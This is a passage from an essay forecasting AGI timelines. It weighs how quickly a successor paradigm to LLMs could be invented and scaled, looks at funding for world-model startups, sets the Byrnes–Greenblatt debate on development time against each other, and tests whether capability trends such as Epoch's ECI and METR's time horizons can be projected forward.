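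However, it should carry little weight now. In 2020, the simple version gave a 2.7% chance of AGI within ten years, and at the end of 2026 it gives 2.6%. The calculation includes none of the progress in AI between those dates. Davidson intended his estimate as a starting point to be revised with other evidence, and there is now a great deal of it.

### The transformer wager

A bet between two researchers, Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush, will soon test a small part of this dispute. Frankle bet that a "Transformer-like model" will still hold the best results on most language-processing benchmarks on 1 January 2027, and Rush bet against him. Traders on Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a market that copies the bet, gave Frankle a 64% chance in April 2026, up from 56% in August 2025.

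Those prices look low for a bet with only months to run, probably because of the wording. Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* used a stricter test. The transformer would lose only to a design as different from it as it was from earlier recurrent networks, which read one word at a time. In December 2025, traders put its chance of remaining state of the art at 97%, though only a few weeks were left. Traders on Manifold's *Will transformer architectures lose their dominant position in deep learning before 2028?* put the chance that it would lose its lead across the main fields of deep learning at 15% in April 2026, but only about six people had traded.

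Hybrid models, which combine full and linear attention layers, make it hard to judge what counts as "Transformer-like". In full attention, the model compares each word with every earlier word, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention instead updates a fixed-size summary with each new word, so the work grows only in proportion to the length, but the summary must lose some detail. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) recommends three to six linear layers for each full one to match a transformer's recall efficiently.

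Ai2, the institute that built Aristo, compared its own hybrid with a transformer word by word. The hybrid was better at predicting nouns, verbs, and words that depend on following what is happening, such as pronouns. Its advantage almost disappeared when the right word repeated something earlier in the text, which a transformer can look up. Companies already use hybrids. Dubach cites Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, which has three linear layers for every full-attention layer, and AI21's Jamba, which has one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers. *Beyond Transformer*, a 2026 survey of the alternatives, concludes that none has displaced attention and that hybrids are the likely future.

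Frankle will probably win. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by computer scientist Judea Pearl* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 models kept the basic architecture of earlier LLMs, although the companies publish too little for outsiders to be certain. Even if Rush wins because the judges decide that a leading hybrid is not "Transformer-like", that hybrid will still be a large network trained to predict text, and LeCun and Sutton will object to it for the same reasons.

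## How fast could a new paradigm grow once money and computers turn to it?

If someone invented a successor to LLMs, researchers would still have to develop it into AGI. This development time, counted from the first papers on the paradigm, could be longer than the wait for those papers. LLMs went from a paper or two to gold-medal scores in olympiad mathematics in seven years. A successor might develop faster if LLM developers spent much of that time building things that now exist.

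### How spending on LLMs grew

OpenAI trained GPT-1 in 2018 on eight graphics chips for a month, which would have cost a few thousand dollars to rent. Later models needed far more:

| Model | Year | Operations in training | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 2018 | 8 × 10¹⁹ | A few thousand dollars |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | $5 million |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | Over $100 million |
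| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | $500 million |

OpenAI published enough to work out the compute for its first two models. Epoch AI estimated the compute for GPT-4 and for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. The costs are also outside estimates, except that Sam Altman has said GPT-4 cost more than $100 million.

Compute grew about six-million-fold between GPT-1 and Grok 4, but very unevenly. It rose nearly 4,000-fold in the two years to GPT-3, or about 60-fold a year. Over the next five years it rose 1,600-fold, or a little over fourfold a year.

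The early growth was so fast because OpenAI was catching up with the computing power that other projects already used. In 2017 DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned without any human games, with about 1.5 × 10²³ operations by OpenAI's estimate, half as many as GPT-3 used three years later. Language models were tiny in 2018 because nobody had a good reason to make them bigger. After GPT-3, LLMs were close to the limit of what anyone could afford, so they could grow only as fast as companies raised money and bought chips.

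A successor to LLMs would start as small as GPT-1 did, but with far more hardware available. If it looked promising in 2030, its developers could in principle increase its compute a million-fold in a couple of years without waiting for a new data centre. This is the best reason to think a new paradigm could develop faster than LLMs did.

The hardware exists because investment rose sharply. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent a little under $70 billion on buildings and equipment in 2018 and about $410 billion in 2025, and they planned about $725 billion for 2026. Some of this pays for warehouses and offices, but AI accounts for most of the increase. Research also grew, and Byrnes put the number of papers on LLMs at about 40,000 by 2025.

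Investors in language models had an unusually good reason to keep paying. In January 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a language model's prediction error fell smoothly as compute rose, roughly in proportion to C^(−0.05), where C is compute. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore cut the error by about 11%. This made it unlikely that a larger model would be a complete waste of money, although the formula did not predict what the model would be able to do. A new method might improve in jumps, or not at all until somebody found a missing piece. Companies would then be slower to bet $500 million on it, even if they already had the chips.

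### What a new method would inherit

Buildings, power supplies and cooling would transfer almost completely to a new paradigm, as would much of the general software for storing data, dividing work among thousands of machines and recovering when one fails.

The chips seem to transfer well too, at least to the alternatives companies are now pursuing. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo at DeepMind, founded Ineffable Intelligence to build AI that learns by trial and error instead of from human text. Adshead (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*, calls the company "anti-LLM", yet it chose Vera Rubin, the same generation of Nvidia chips that LLM developers are buying. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had relied mainly on Google's chips, but The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's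 AI lab* reports that it will now also use Vera Rubin and expects ten times as much computing capacity.

Specialised software is a harder case, and Byrnes argued about it with other users of the Effective Altruism Forum. He cited PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks, as one tool that has improved since 2018. A feature added in 2023 makes some PyTorch programs run up to twice as fast. A critic replied that developers had tuned such tools for the current kind of AI. Expecting them to speed up a different paradigm, the critic said, is like expecting the engineering behind Google's search engine to have made LLMs easy in 2020.

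Byrnes accepted that some of the tools would be useless, but said the analogy supported him. Between about 2010 and 2015, companies built systems for storing and processing huge amounts of data, mostly for other purposes, and these did help deep learning and then LLMs. He also noted that people use JAX, Google's counterpart to PyTorch, for calculations unrelated to deep learning. The two sides came close to agreeing that general tools would carry over, and that tools for neural networks would help more the more the new method resembled a neural network.

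Training data may be the largest resource that does not transfer to a new paradigm. LLM developers started with the internet, which billions of people had filled with text for free. Silver, quoted in City AM's *Former Deepmind star lands $1.1bn backing for AI startup*, compares human data to a fossil fuel and learning from experience to a renewable one. But a system that learns from experience needs an environment to learn in. This was easy to provide for Go, because a program can simulate the game perfectly from a page of rules and play millions of games against itself. Nobody has a comparable simulator of a hospital or a law firm. Ineffable plans to train its agents in simulated environments, so it will have to build ones rich enough that what the agents learn is useful outside them. World models have less of a problem because they can learn from video, which is plentiful.

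### The hardware lottery

In her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*, Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, gave the best-known reason to doubt that existing chips would help a new paradigm. She argued that research ideas often win because they suit the available hardware and software, whether or not they are better than their rivals. Her main example was neural networks, which need enormous numbers of simple multiplications at once, whereas the processors of the 1980s and 1990s were built to carry out varied instructions one after another. Graphics chips happened to suit neural networks because drawing a video game needs the same kind of arithmetic. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, a Stanford group trained a network of similar size on three machines with graphics chips.

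Hooker warned that the next good idea could lack suitable hardware, as neural networks did before graphics chips. Chip designers have since specialised further in multiplying large, dense tables of numbers, which makes today's methods cheaper to run and unusual ones relatively more expensive. This may have held back capsule networks, an image-recognition design that Hinton and two colleagues proposed in 2017. Two Google engineers, Paul Barham and Michael Isard, reported in 2019 that the design's main operations ran badly on standard chips and software, so researchers struggled to test it at a useful size. Hooker estimated that developing a new chip takes two to three years and costs tens of millions of dollars.

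How useful current chips would be depends on the new paradigm. LeCun's world models and Silver's agents are neural networks, so they mostly need operations that these chips do well. Genewein and colleagues think the field could also shift to networks whose units fire in pulses, but these do little work at any moment and would leave most of a graphics chip idle. Chollet recommends searching for short programs, which involves many branching decisions that ordinary processors handle better than graphics chips.

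The industry can now easily afford a new chip and can tolerate a delay of two or three years, so existing chips probably affect which ideas researchers pursue more than how fast a successful idea grows. Researchers can test an idea in an afternoon if it runs well on existing chips, so a method that suits those chips is likely to succeed first and then grow quickly. If AGI needs a method that does not suit them, that method could remain obscure for decades, as neural networks did. This would lengthen the wait before the method catches on but leave the time needed to develop it afterward more or less unchanged.

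Money may not move to a new paradigm as easily as computers would. The field is most likely to change paradigm during a long stall in LLM progress, but a stall would also frighten the investors who pay for data centres. They would stop funding new chips, though the ones already installed would become cheap to rent. Something similar happened after 2001, when telecoms companies had laid far more optical fibre than they could sell. Many went bankrupt, and internet companies later used the fibre at a fraction of its original cost. Chips wear out and go out of date in a few years, so a new paradigm would have to appear fairly soon after a crash to benefit from the cheap ones.

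### What other methods have raised

The forum sceptics doubted that unfashionable ideas would receive any money. One cited Sutton, who has complained that fundamental AI research is hard to fund, even though his fame makes it easier for him than for most people. The sceptic suggested that an unknown researcher with the crucial idea for AGI is probably now working on an LLM that takes orders at a McDonald's drive-through.

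Within months, investors were funding this kind of research, though not by unknown researchers. Observer's *Yann LeCun’s Paris A.I. Startup AMI Labs Raises Record $1B Seed Round* (2026) reports that LeCun's company completed its first large sale of shares on 10 March 2026, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money. It raised $1.03 billion, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said the company could not release a product in three months or have revenue in six, because it "starts with fundamental research".

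Silver's Ineffable Intelligence raised slightly more in April 2026, $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion. This counts against Sutton's complaint, because Silver's plan is close to Sutton's own. The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round* notes that the two co-wrote a paper predicting that AI would come to learn mainly from experience. The company has also attracted people who could easily have worked on LLMs. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company announced six new "cofounders" in September, some from Google DeepMind.

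Several other companies are building world models. Observer lists World Labs, founded by the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, which raised $1 billion in February 2026, and General Intuition, which raised $134 million the previous October. Odyssey raised $310 million in June at a valuation of $1.45 billion (Dotson, 2026, *Odyssey raises $310M at $1.45B valuation to transform AI model simulation*). In September, Emulate, a startup from former DeepMind world-model researchers, was in talks to raise $700 million but had not yet closed the deal (Dina, 2026, *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M*).

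Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has raised the most, but reports differ on how much. The Decoder reports about $2 billion before Nvidia invested an undisclosed sum in July 2026. The Russian news site The Insider, in *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера*, reports more than $3 billion before the deal and several billion from Nvidia. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (late August 2026) gives a total of $7 billion. Sutskever says his company studies "overlooked aspects of how the human brain functions", but if its first product is a language model, the company may be improving LLMs more than replacing them.

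Excluding Safe Superintelligence and the unfinished deal, these companies have raised about $3.6 billion, half of one percent of what the four largest technology companies planned to spend on buildings and equipment in 2026. But research on a new method costs little until someone has to scale it up. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, a year before GPT-3, which is about as much as AMI Labs raised in its first round.

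In 2025, a commenter on one of Byrnes's essays estimated that a brain performs perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations while a person grows up, and that a training run of that size cost about $200,000. The commenter expected the price to fall to about $30,000 within five years. At the 2025 price, AMI Labs could afford around 5,000 such runs, so researchers can now try many different ways of learning with as much computation as a brain uses, which nobody could have done in the 1990s at any price.

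The estimate is very uncertain. Joseph Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy reviewed the evidence in 2020 and considered anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second plausible for a brain, which puts the cost of a thirty-year run between about $6,000 and $60 million. A company with a billion dollars could afford a run even at the highest figure, but not 5,000 of them. But enough compute doesn't guarantee success. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10²³ operations and was nowhere near human intelligence, so a new paradigm would have to use the same compute much better. The commenter also acknowledged that evolution did a vast amount of searching before any human brain started to learn, and researchers may need to repeat some of it.

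Sutton's complaint now seems wrong about famous researchers, though it may be right about everyone else. Investors funded LeCun, Silver, Li and Sutskever to try something different after they had made their names with deep learning. LeBrun predicted that within six months every company would call itself a world-model company to raise money, so some of the money for alternatives may be going to companies that have only adopted a fashionable label.

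### The seven-year dispute

Byrnes had his longest argument about development time with a sceptic who put the chance of AGI by 2032 well below 0.1%. The sceptic believed that some other paradigm, not LLMs, would eventually reach AGI, but thought it "extremely unlikely" that a new one could go from conception to AGI within seven years.

Byrnes replied that in 2018, the next seven years of progress in LLMs would have sounded just as unlikely. An obscure method went on to attract hundreds of billions of dollars, pass written exams in nearly every subject and solve olympiad problems it had never seen. He concluded that giving a new paradigm less than a 10% chance of reaching AGI in seven years was overconfident. He would start nearer 50%, because some things in AI take less than seven years and others take more, but he would not have bothered to argue with someone who said "under 20%".

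The sceptic made three main replies:

- A lot of progress is not necessarily enough progress. LLMs were not AGI after seven years, and even people who expected them to get there soon mostly thought they needed another two to seven, which makes nine to fourteen years in total.
- The answer depends on which example we choose. Backpropagation dates from 1970 in its earliest form, and AlexNet came about 41 years later. From the first mathematical model of a neural network in 1943 to AlphaGo's victory in 2016 took 73 years.
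- People with an alternative in hand don't expect to finish in seven years. LeCun published his plan in 2022 and said in 2024 that it would take at least another decade, "and probably much more". Sutton, whose Alberta Plan also dates from 2022, gave a 25% chance that we would understand intelligence by 2030.

The first reply is correct, and it has become stronger. Counting from GPT-1, LLMs were more than eight years old at the end of 2026, and on most definitions they are still not AGI, so they are not an example of a paradigm that reached AGI in seven years. If Hassabis is right about 2028 or 2029, LLMs will have taken ten or eleven years, and if AGI arrives at Alexander's median date of 2034, sixteen. Byrnes's example does show that an enormous amount of development can fit into seven years, even when the hardware has to be built along the way. This is enough to defeat a claim of "extremely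 unlikely" that has no other support, and the sceptic admitted that the claim was based on an intuition.

The 41 years are weaker evidence than they seem about how fast a new paradigm could grow with money and computers behind it, because for most of that time there was little money, few researchers and computers that were far too slow. The figure also falls to 26 years if the count starts in 1986, when backpropagation became popular. As Hooker argues, the example shows that a lack of suitable hardware can hold back a good method for decades, but a successor to LLMs would face that problem only if it could not use today's chips.

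LeCun's estimate is better evidence because he was judging a particular plan. But researchers don't have a good record of predicting how long their own projects will take, which weakens the estimate, and the sceptic rightly warned against treating it as a forecast. LeCun also made it before AMI Labs had raised any money.

Some of the sceptic's other evidence was soon out of date. In the same discussion, the sceptic mentioned that the best systems scored below 30% on the second version of Chollet's ARC puzzles, but LLM-based systems passed 50% within about three months. The sceptic also said that a model able to read the mathematical literature and produce new proofs would count as having a novel idea, and the mathematics of autumn 2026 seems to meet that test. These results don't show how long a different paradigm would take, but anyone surprised by both within a year should be less sure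 of their forecast for the next seven years.

Byrnes and the sceptic also disagreed about when to start counting a paradigm's years of development. The sceptic counted from conception, while Byrnes pointed out that the right idea may already be ten years old and unnoticed. He agreed that the full route from the first obscure paper usually takes much longer than seven years, but he expects a short last stretch after a method becomes impressive enough for people to notice it. Separating the two periods removes much of their disagreement, because a paradigm can take thirty years in total and still surprise most people in the last three.

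### A simple algorithm and a small team

Byrnes (2025) goes much further in *Foom & Doom 1*. He guesses that it will take only 0–30 person-years of research to get from the next paradigm's first impressive results to superintelligence, AI that is far better than people at working things out in essentially every field. A team of ten could finish that much research in three years or less, and he expects the gap to last between zero and two calendar years. By his account, the scenario *AI 2027* allows millions of person-years for a similar advance.

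Byrnes's main reason is the human brain. Its outer layer, the cortex, has much the same structure throughout and seems to learn almost everything from experience, so he thinks it runs one fairly simple learning algorithm. People have only about 25,000 genes, which also have to describe the rest of the body, so the design cannot be very long. People later invented farming and rockets with the same brain that had evolved on the savannah. Byrnes believes that LLMs lack this algorithm and need huge amounts of compute and engineering to make up for it. A system that had it would need perhaps a thousandth of the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-4. At the commenter's 2025 price, that would cost about $13,000.

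The second part of his argument explains why the impressive results would come so late. LLMs imitate human text, which made them useful quickly but should make it hard for them to go far beyond what people know. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaGo Zero did, so it would be worse than LLMs for most of its development and attract little attention. By the time it could do something LLMs could not, nearly all the hard problems would already be solved, and it would need only a little more training to surpass human ability.

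Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, answered in the comments. He thinks weaker versions of the new paradigm will come first, and that developers will combine them with LLMs or train them partly on human data because this will produce useful results sooner. He also expects the first strong versions to be inefficient and need large clusters of chips. More than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a single gaming computer, he expects somebody to use a much bigger machine to train a system that can automate a good part of AI research. A simple central idea does not imply quick development. Greenblatt says a thirty-page guide could explain the core of an LLM, but LLMs still took years of work.

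In the Go example, he estimated that each tenfold increase in training compute improved AlphaGo Zero by about two to four standard deviations of human players' skill. Going from a skilled amateur to well beyond the world champion is about 5.5 standard deviations, so it would take roughly 30 to 300 times as much compute. For AI that matches the best people at general work, he expects each tenfold increase to add only about 1.2 standard deviations, so the same improvement would take nearly 40,000 times as much compute. A laboratory already using its largest cluster could not increase its compute that much in a week.

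Another commenter objected that evolution improves animals in small steps, each useful in itself, so the brain's algorithm is probably a collection of perhaps twenty innovations. On this view, researchers who had found only some of them would already have something worth using. Byrnes replied that a partial version would not be impressive if LLMs could do the same things better.

The history of game-playing programs gives both Byrnes and Greenblatt some support, though it fits Greenblatt's account better. DeepMind's AlphaZero, a more general version of AlphaGo Zero, overtook the strongest chess program after four hours of training, which is as abrupt as anything Byrnes describes. But it used 5,000 specialised chips to generate its practice games, and DeepMind had already spent several years building weaker programs. The growth of LLMs also fits Greenblatt's account, since they came in a series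 of increasingly useful versions that each needed more chips.

In 2026, investors have put billions into world models and learning from experience before either has beaten LLMs at general intellectual work. This counts against one detail of Byrnes's argument, that a new paradigm will struggle for attention and money until it can do things LLMs cannot. Claude's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis, which went well beyond what any search engine does, also makes it harder to defend his prediction that LLMs would remain research aids, in the same category as Google or PyTorch. In the same essay, Byrnes used the hypothesis to show that an idea can stay undiscovered for a long time despite a large reward, and that point still stands because the proof took 167 years to find.

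If a small team can reach superintelligence with a few chips, existing data centres would hardly matter to a new paradigm, and the lack of a visible rival to LLMs in 2035 would be weak evidence against AGI by 2039. If Greenblatt is right, the data centres could speed up its development a great deal, but forecasters should see weaker versions of the new paradigm some years before AGI. He expects the transition to take between six months and a few years, with some chance of about a decade, which is still fast compared with most technologies.

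### Waiting and development together

We can now combine the waiting time with the development time. Suppose that AGI needs one new paradigm as important as LLMs, that nobody has yet invented it, and that it will take d years to develop. The end of 2039 is 13 years after the end of 2026, so AGI arrives by then only if the first papers appear within 13 − d years. Under the rule that Alexander uses, the chance of this is

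P(AGI by the end of 2039) = (13 − d)/(13 − d + a)

where a is the age of the paradigm to be matched. LLMs are nine years old counting from the transformer. With a development time of seven years, discovery has to happen within six, and the chance is 6/15, or 40%. The table adds other development times, and a second column for a change as large as deep learning, which is sixteen years old by Alexander's dating:

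| Development time | Latest year for the first papers | Chance if a = 9 | Chance if a = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 2036 | 53% | 38% |
| 5 years | 2034 | 47% | 33% |
| 7 years | 2032 | 40% | 27% |
| 10 years | 2029 | 25% | 16% |
| 20 years | 2019 | 0% | 0% |

In every row, all of the probability falls in the 2030s, except for a very small amount on the boundary in the first row. Even if development takes only three years, a paradigm not invented by the end of 2026 could not produce AGI before the very end of 2029.

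If a new paradigm takes twenty years to develop into AGI, AGI can arrive by 2039 only if the method already existed in 2019. LeCun's 2022 plan would not reach AGI until 2042. Byrnes's point about forgotten papers matters here because a successor that is already ten years old could reach AGI in the 2030s even if it develops slowly.

Nobody knows how long development would take, and putting the average time into the formula gives the wrong answer. Suppose 3, 7 and 20 years are equally likely. The average is 10 years, for which the table gives a 25% chance, but the average of the three chances is 31%. The second figure is higher because the chance for a very long development time can't fall below zero, so it doesn't fully offset the higher chance for a very short one.

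Most of the other assumptions make the result too high. The formula assumes that the next paradigm is the right one and that its development succeeds. If there is only a 50% chance that both are true, the 40% becomes 20%. If AGI needs two such paradigms and the first papers on both must appear by the end of 2032, the chance is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. The formula also treats the two periods as independent, although a later invention would probably have more hardware available and develop faster. It leaves out any help from AI systems with the research, which would shorten both periods.

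Seven to ten years seems a reasonable central guess for how long a method that runs on existing chips would take to develop. LLMs have already taken longer than seven years, but a successor would not have to wait for data centres to be built. If the next paradigm has about a 50% chance of being the right one, the probability of AGI by the end of 2039 is then between 12% and 20%. The commenter who estimated the cost of the brain-sized training run made a similar judgement, putting the chance of AGI within ten years at about 20% if progress on LLMs petered out. These estimates all assume that LLMs fail to reach AGI, so they are roughly a lower bound for the overall forecast.

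## Can trends be projected through a change of paradigm?

The main objection to Byrnes's argument is that if AI progress follows a steady trend whichever method is in use, we can project that trend to 2036 without guessing about a method that hasn't been invented yet. Shane Legg's forecasts give this objection some support, since they relied on growing computing power and have held up well so far.

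The standard example is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling roughly every year and predicted that this would continue. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, the pattern held for more than fifty years. In that time chipmakers changed the basic design of the transistor more than once, and nobody had to foresee the new designs to project the trend.

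Alexander makes the same argument about AI in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, where he also estimates that a successor to LLMs is about nine years away. He says that new paradigms have let researchers keep turning more compute into better results after an old method stopped doing so efficiently. If LLMs stall, he expects a delay of only a few months before progress continues from where they left off, "going at the same rate".

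Even Moore's law did not keep the same rate. In 1975 Moore changed his doubling time from one year to two, which cut the projected growth over ten years from 1,000-fold to 32-fold. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, note that computers have improved faster than exponentially over long spans, so Moore's law may be a good approximation only for fifty years or less. One of the studies they cite, by the economist William Nordhaus, found a sharp acceleration around the Second World War, when electronic machines began to replace mechanical ones. Clock speeds, by contrast, rose exponentially for decades, then almost stopped rising in the mid-2000s because faster chips overheated. Projecting from decades of data in 2000 would have worked well for transistor counts but badly for clock speeds.

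### Training compute after 2010

Training compute is the only one of AI's main trends with data from well before deep learning. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected estimates for 123 important systems dating back to 1952. They found that compute doubled about every 21 months before 2010, close to Moore's law, and about every six months afterwards, with no sudden jump around 2010.

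A forecaster in 2010 had 58 years of data on compute. Extending that trend to 2022 would have predicted about 110-fold growth, but at the new rate compute grew about 40 million-fold, so the projection would have been too low by a factor of about 370,000. The old trend probably reflected cheaper chips and fairly steady budgets. Deep learning gave companies a reason to spend more, which a forecaster could not have foreseen by studying chips.

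The new slope was also hard to measure. From late 2015, beginning with AlphaGo, large companies trained some models with roughly 100 times the compute of ordinary ones. Sevilla and colleagues found that compute for these large models doubled about every ten months, although they were not confident that the models formed a separate group. In 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI had estimated a doubling time of 3.4 months from 15 systems. Over the next four years, compute would grow 18,000-fold at their rate and 29-fold at the ten-month rate.

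### The faster pace since 2024

Two newer trends track what AI can do. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks into one number per model. Epoch AI estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, so it can compare models that were tested on different benchmarks. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score rose by 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, nearly 90% faster. The 90% confidence interval is wide, from 1.3 to 3.1 times as fast, because the estimate depends on only 17 record-setting models.

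Growth in METR's time horizon sped up at around the same time. METR originally found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but later estimates put the doubling time at about four months. In figures republished by Epoch AI, for example, the horizon rose from 19 minutes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to almost five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

These probably reflect the same change. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 8.3 points a year, the horizon would double about every seven months, and at 15.5 points, about every four months. Both measures rely heavily on programming, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent measures would be.

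The obvious explanation is reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI progress and tested how well each curve predicted later results. Progress had sped up on three of the measures: the ECI, METR's horizon and an index of mathematics tests. Overall, the best fit used separate lines for reasoning models and other models. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. In a later analysis, Epoch AI found that the ECI record had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for other models.

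But some of the acceleration seems to have come earlier. Epoch AI's best estimate is that growth in the ECI sped up on 8 April 2024, and the 90% interval for that date ends in August, before the first reasoning model came out. This evidence is not decisive, because Epoch AI fitted a line that could change slope but not jump. If the record jumped in September, the line would have had to bend earlier to reach the higher scores.

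Models without reasoning also began to improve faster. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024, the best ECI score rose by 1.4 points. By February 2025, less than eleven months later, the best model without reasoning scored another 10 points higher. On METR's tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had nearly three times GPT-4 Turbo's horizon before any reasoning model existed. Its October 2024 version had a horizon of 30 minutes, compared with 22 for OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview. Reasoning models therefore seem to explain much of the fast pace since late 2024, but not how it began. GPT-4 may also have been so far above the trend that the following year looked unusually slow.

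The acceleration may be narrower than these measures suggest. Epoch AI points out that they consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Progress on its fourth measure did not accelerate. That measure is based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools. However, it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

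The size of the bend also depends on how researchers build the scale. *General capability*, an essay on the forum of the forecaster Nuño Sempere, compares the ECI to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 is not necessarily the same improvement as going from 85 to 100. METR's time horizon is measured in a natural unit, but METR still has to choose the tasks. When it added longer tasks and removed flawed ones for *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, although no AI system had changed. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Over ten years, the difference between doubling every 109 days and every 89 days changes the projected time horizon by a factor of about 185.

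### What the bends say about a new paradigm

Neither capability trend covers a clear change of paradigm. METR's begins with GPT-2 in 2019 and Epoch AI's begins with models from December 2021, so both consist entirely of LLMs. If reasoning models are an evolution of LLMs, the trends include no change of the kind Alexander describes, but if they are a new paradigm, the trends include one change and the rate did not stay the same.

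Older capability trends span a change of paradigm, but each covers a single task. The trends on ImageNet and at Go both broke when deep networks arrived. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* adds that someone in 2013 could have projected speech-recognition scores to 2015, but could not have anticipated the rapid progress in reading comprehension after 2016.

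Alexander's claim that a new paradigm need not bring a long standstill is better supported. Progress continued through all of these changes. But the old methods had not completely stalled first, so the cases do not show what happens when researchers have to find a replacement. The cases also include only new methods that succeeded. A method usually takes over because it works better than the old one, so we should expect a steeper slope afterwards.

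Someone who trusts trends could argue that the acceleration is itself the trend. Epoch AI tested this by including curves that steepen over time, one of which reaches infinity at a finite date. Several of these curves fitted individual measures nearly as well as separate lines for reasoning models and other models did, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise rate of growth. Its main test was how well a curve predicted the next six months, and curves that are hard to tell apart over six months can differ widely after ten years.

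The next bend could also be downward. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, argues that companies have increased reinforcement learning very quickly because it started as a small share of their compute. Once it is a large share, it can grow only as fast as total compute, so the essay predicts a return to slower progress in 2026 or 2027. This is plausible, but the ECI had shown no slowdown by mid-2026.

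The evidence therefore favours Byrnes over Alexander on whether the rate of progress stays the same.

### Ten years at three speeds

A change of slope that looks small on a chart has a very large effect over ten years. The table projects METR's 80% horizon, starting from the 3 hours and 6 minutes that METR estimated for the early version of Mythos in May 2026. A working year is 2,000 hours, and a career is 40 of those years.

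| Doubling time | Doublings in ten years | Growth in ten years | Horizon of one working year | Horizon of one career |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 17 | 145,000-fold | Late 2031 | Late 2034 |
| 4 months | 30 | 1 billion-fold | Mid-2029 | Spring 2031 |
| 89 days | 41 | 2 trillion-fold | Summer 2028 | End of 2029 |

The ten-year figures are too large to take literally. At the four-month rate, the horizon in 2036 would be more than a million working years, and nobody could time a person on such a task. The dates are more useful because they show that the choice of slope can move a milestone into or out of the 2030s. They don't predict when AGI will arrive, since an AI could complete very long programming projects and still be unable to do many other jobs.

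The starting point is uncertain too. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR estimated a 50% horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. That range spans nearly four doublings, or about fifteen months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months.

### How much error to expect

Farmer and Lafond measured how wrong projections of this kind usually are. They used historical costs for 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing, plastics and beer. For each one, they started from past dates, projected the recent rate of improvement forward, and compared the result with what happened. They based each projection on six years of prices, which produced 6,391 forecasts up to twenty years ahead.

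They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is the average yearly change, and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. Shocks are permanent, so after a lucky year the technology continues from its new, lower cost instead of returning to the old trend line.

Suppose a forecaster estimates μ from m yearly changes and projects it τ years ahead. There are two sources of error:

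- The future contains τ new shocks, each with variance K², which add τK².
- The estimate of μ is an average of m noisy changes, so its variance is K²/m. The forecaster repeats the same mistake for τ years, which multiplies this variance by τ² and adds τ²K²/m.

If the shocks are independent, the variance of the forecast error is therefore

K²(τ + τ²/m)

This confirms the formula, but the formula needs two corrections. First, a forecaster must also estimate K from the same short record, which multiplies the expected squared error, in units of the estimated K², by (m − 1)/(m − 3). Second, the real errors had about twice the variance that independent shocks would produce, because good years tend to follow good years. The formula matched the errors well once Farmer and Lafond added a correlation between neighbouring shocks.

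METR's series covers about seven years, so m is 7, and τ is 10 for a ten-year forecast. The expression in brackets is 10 + 100/7, or about 24.3. More than half of this, 14.3, comes from not knowing the true rate of progress. With thirty years of data, that part would fall to 3.3.

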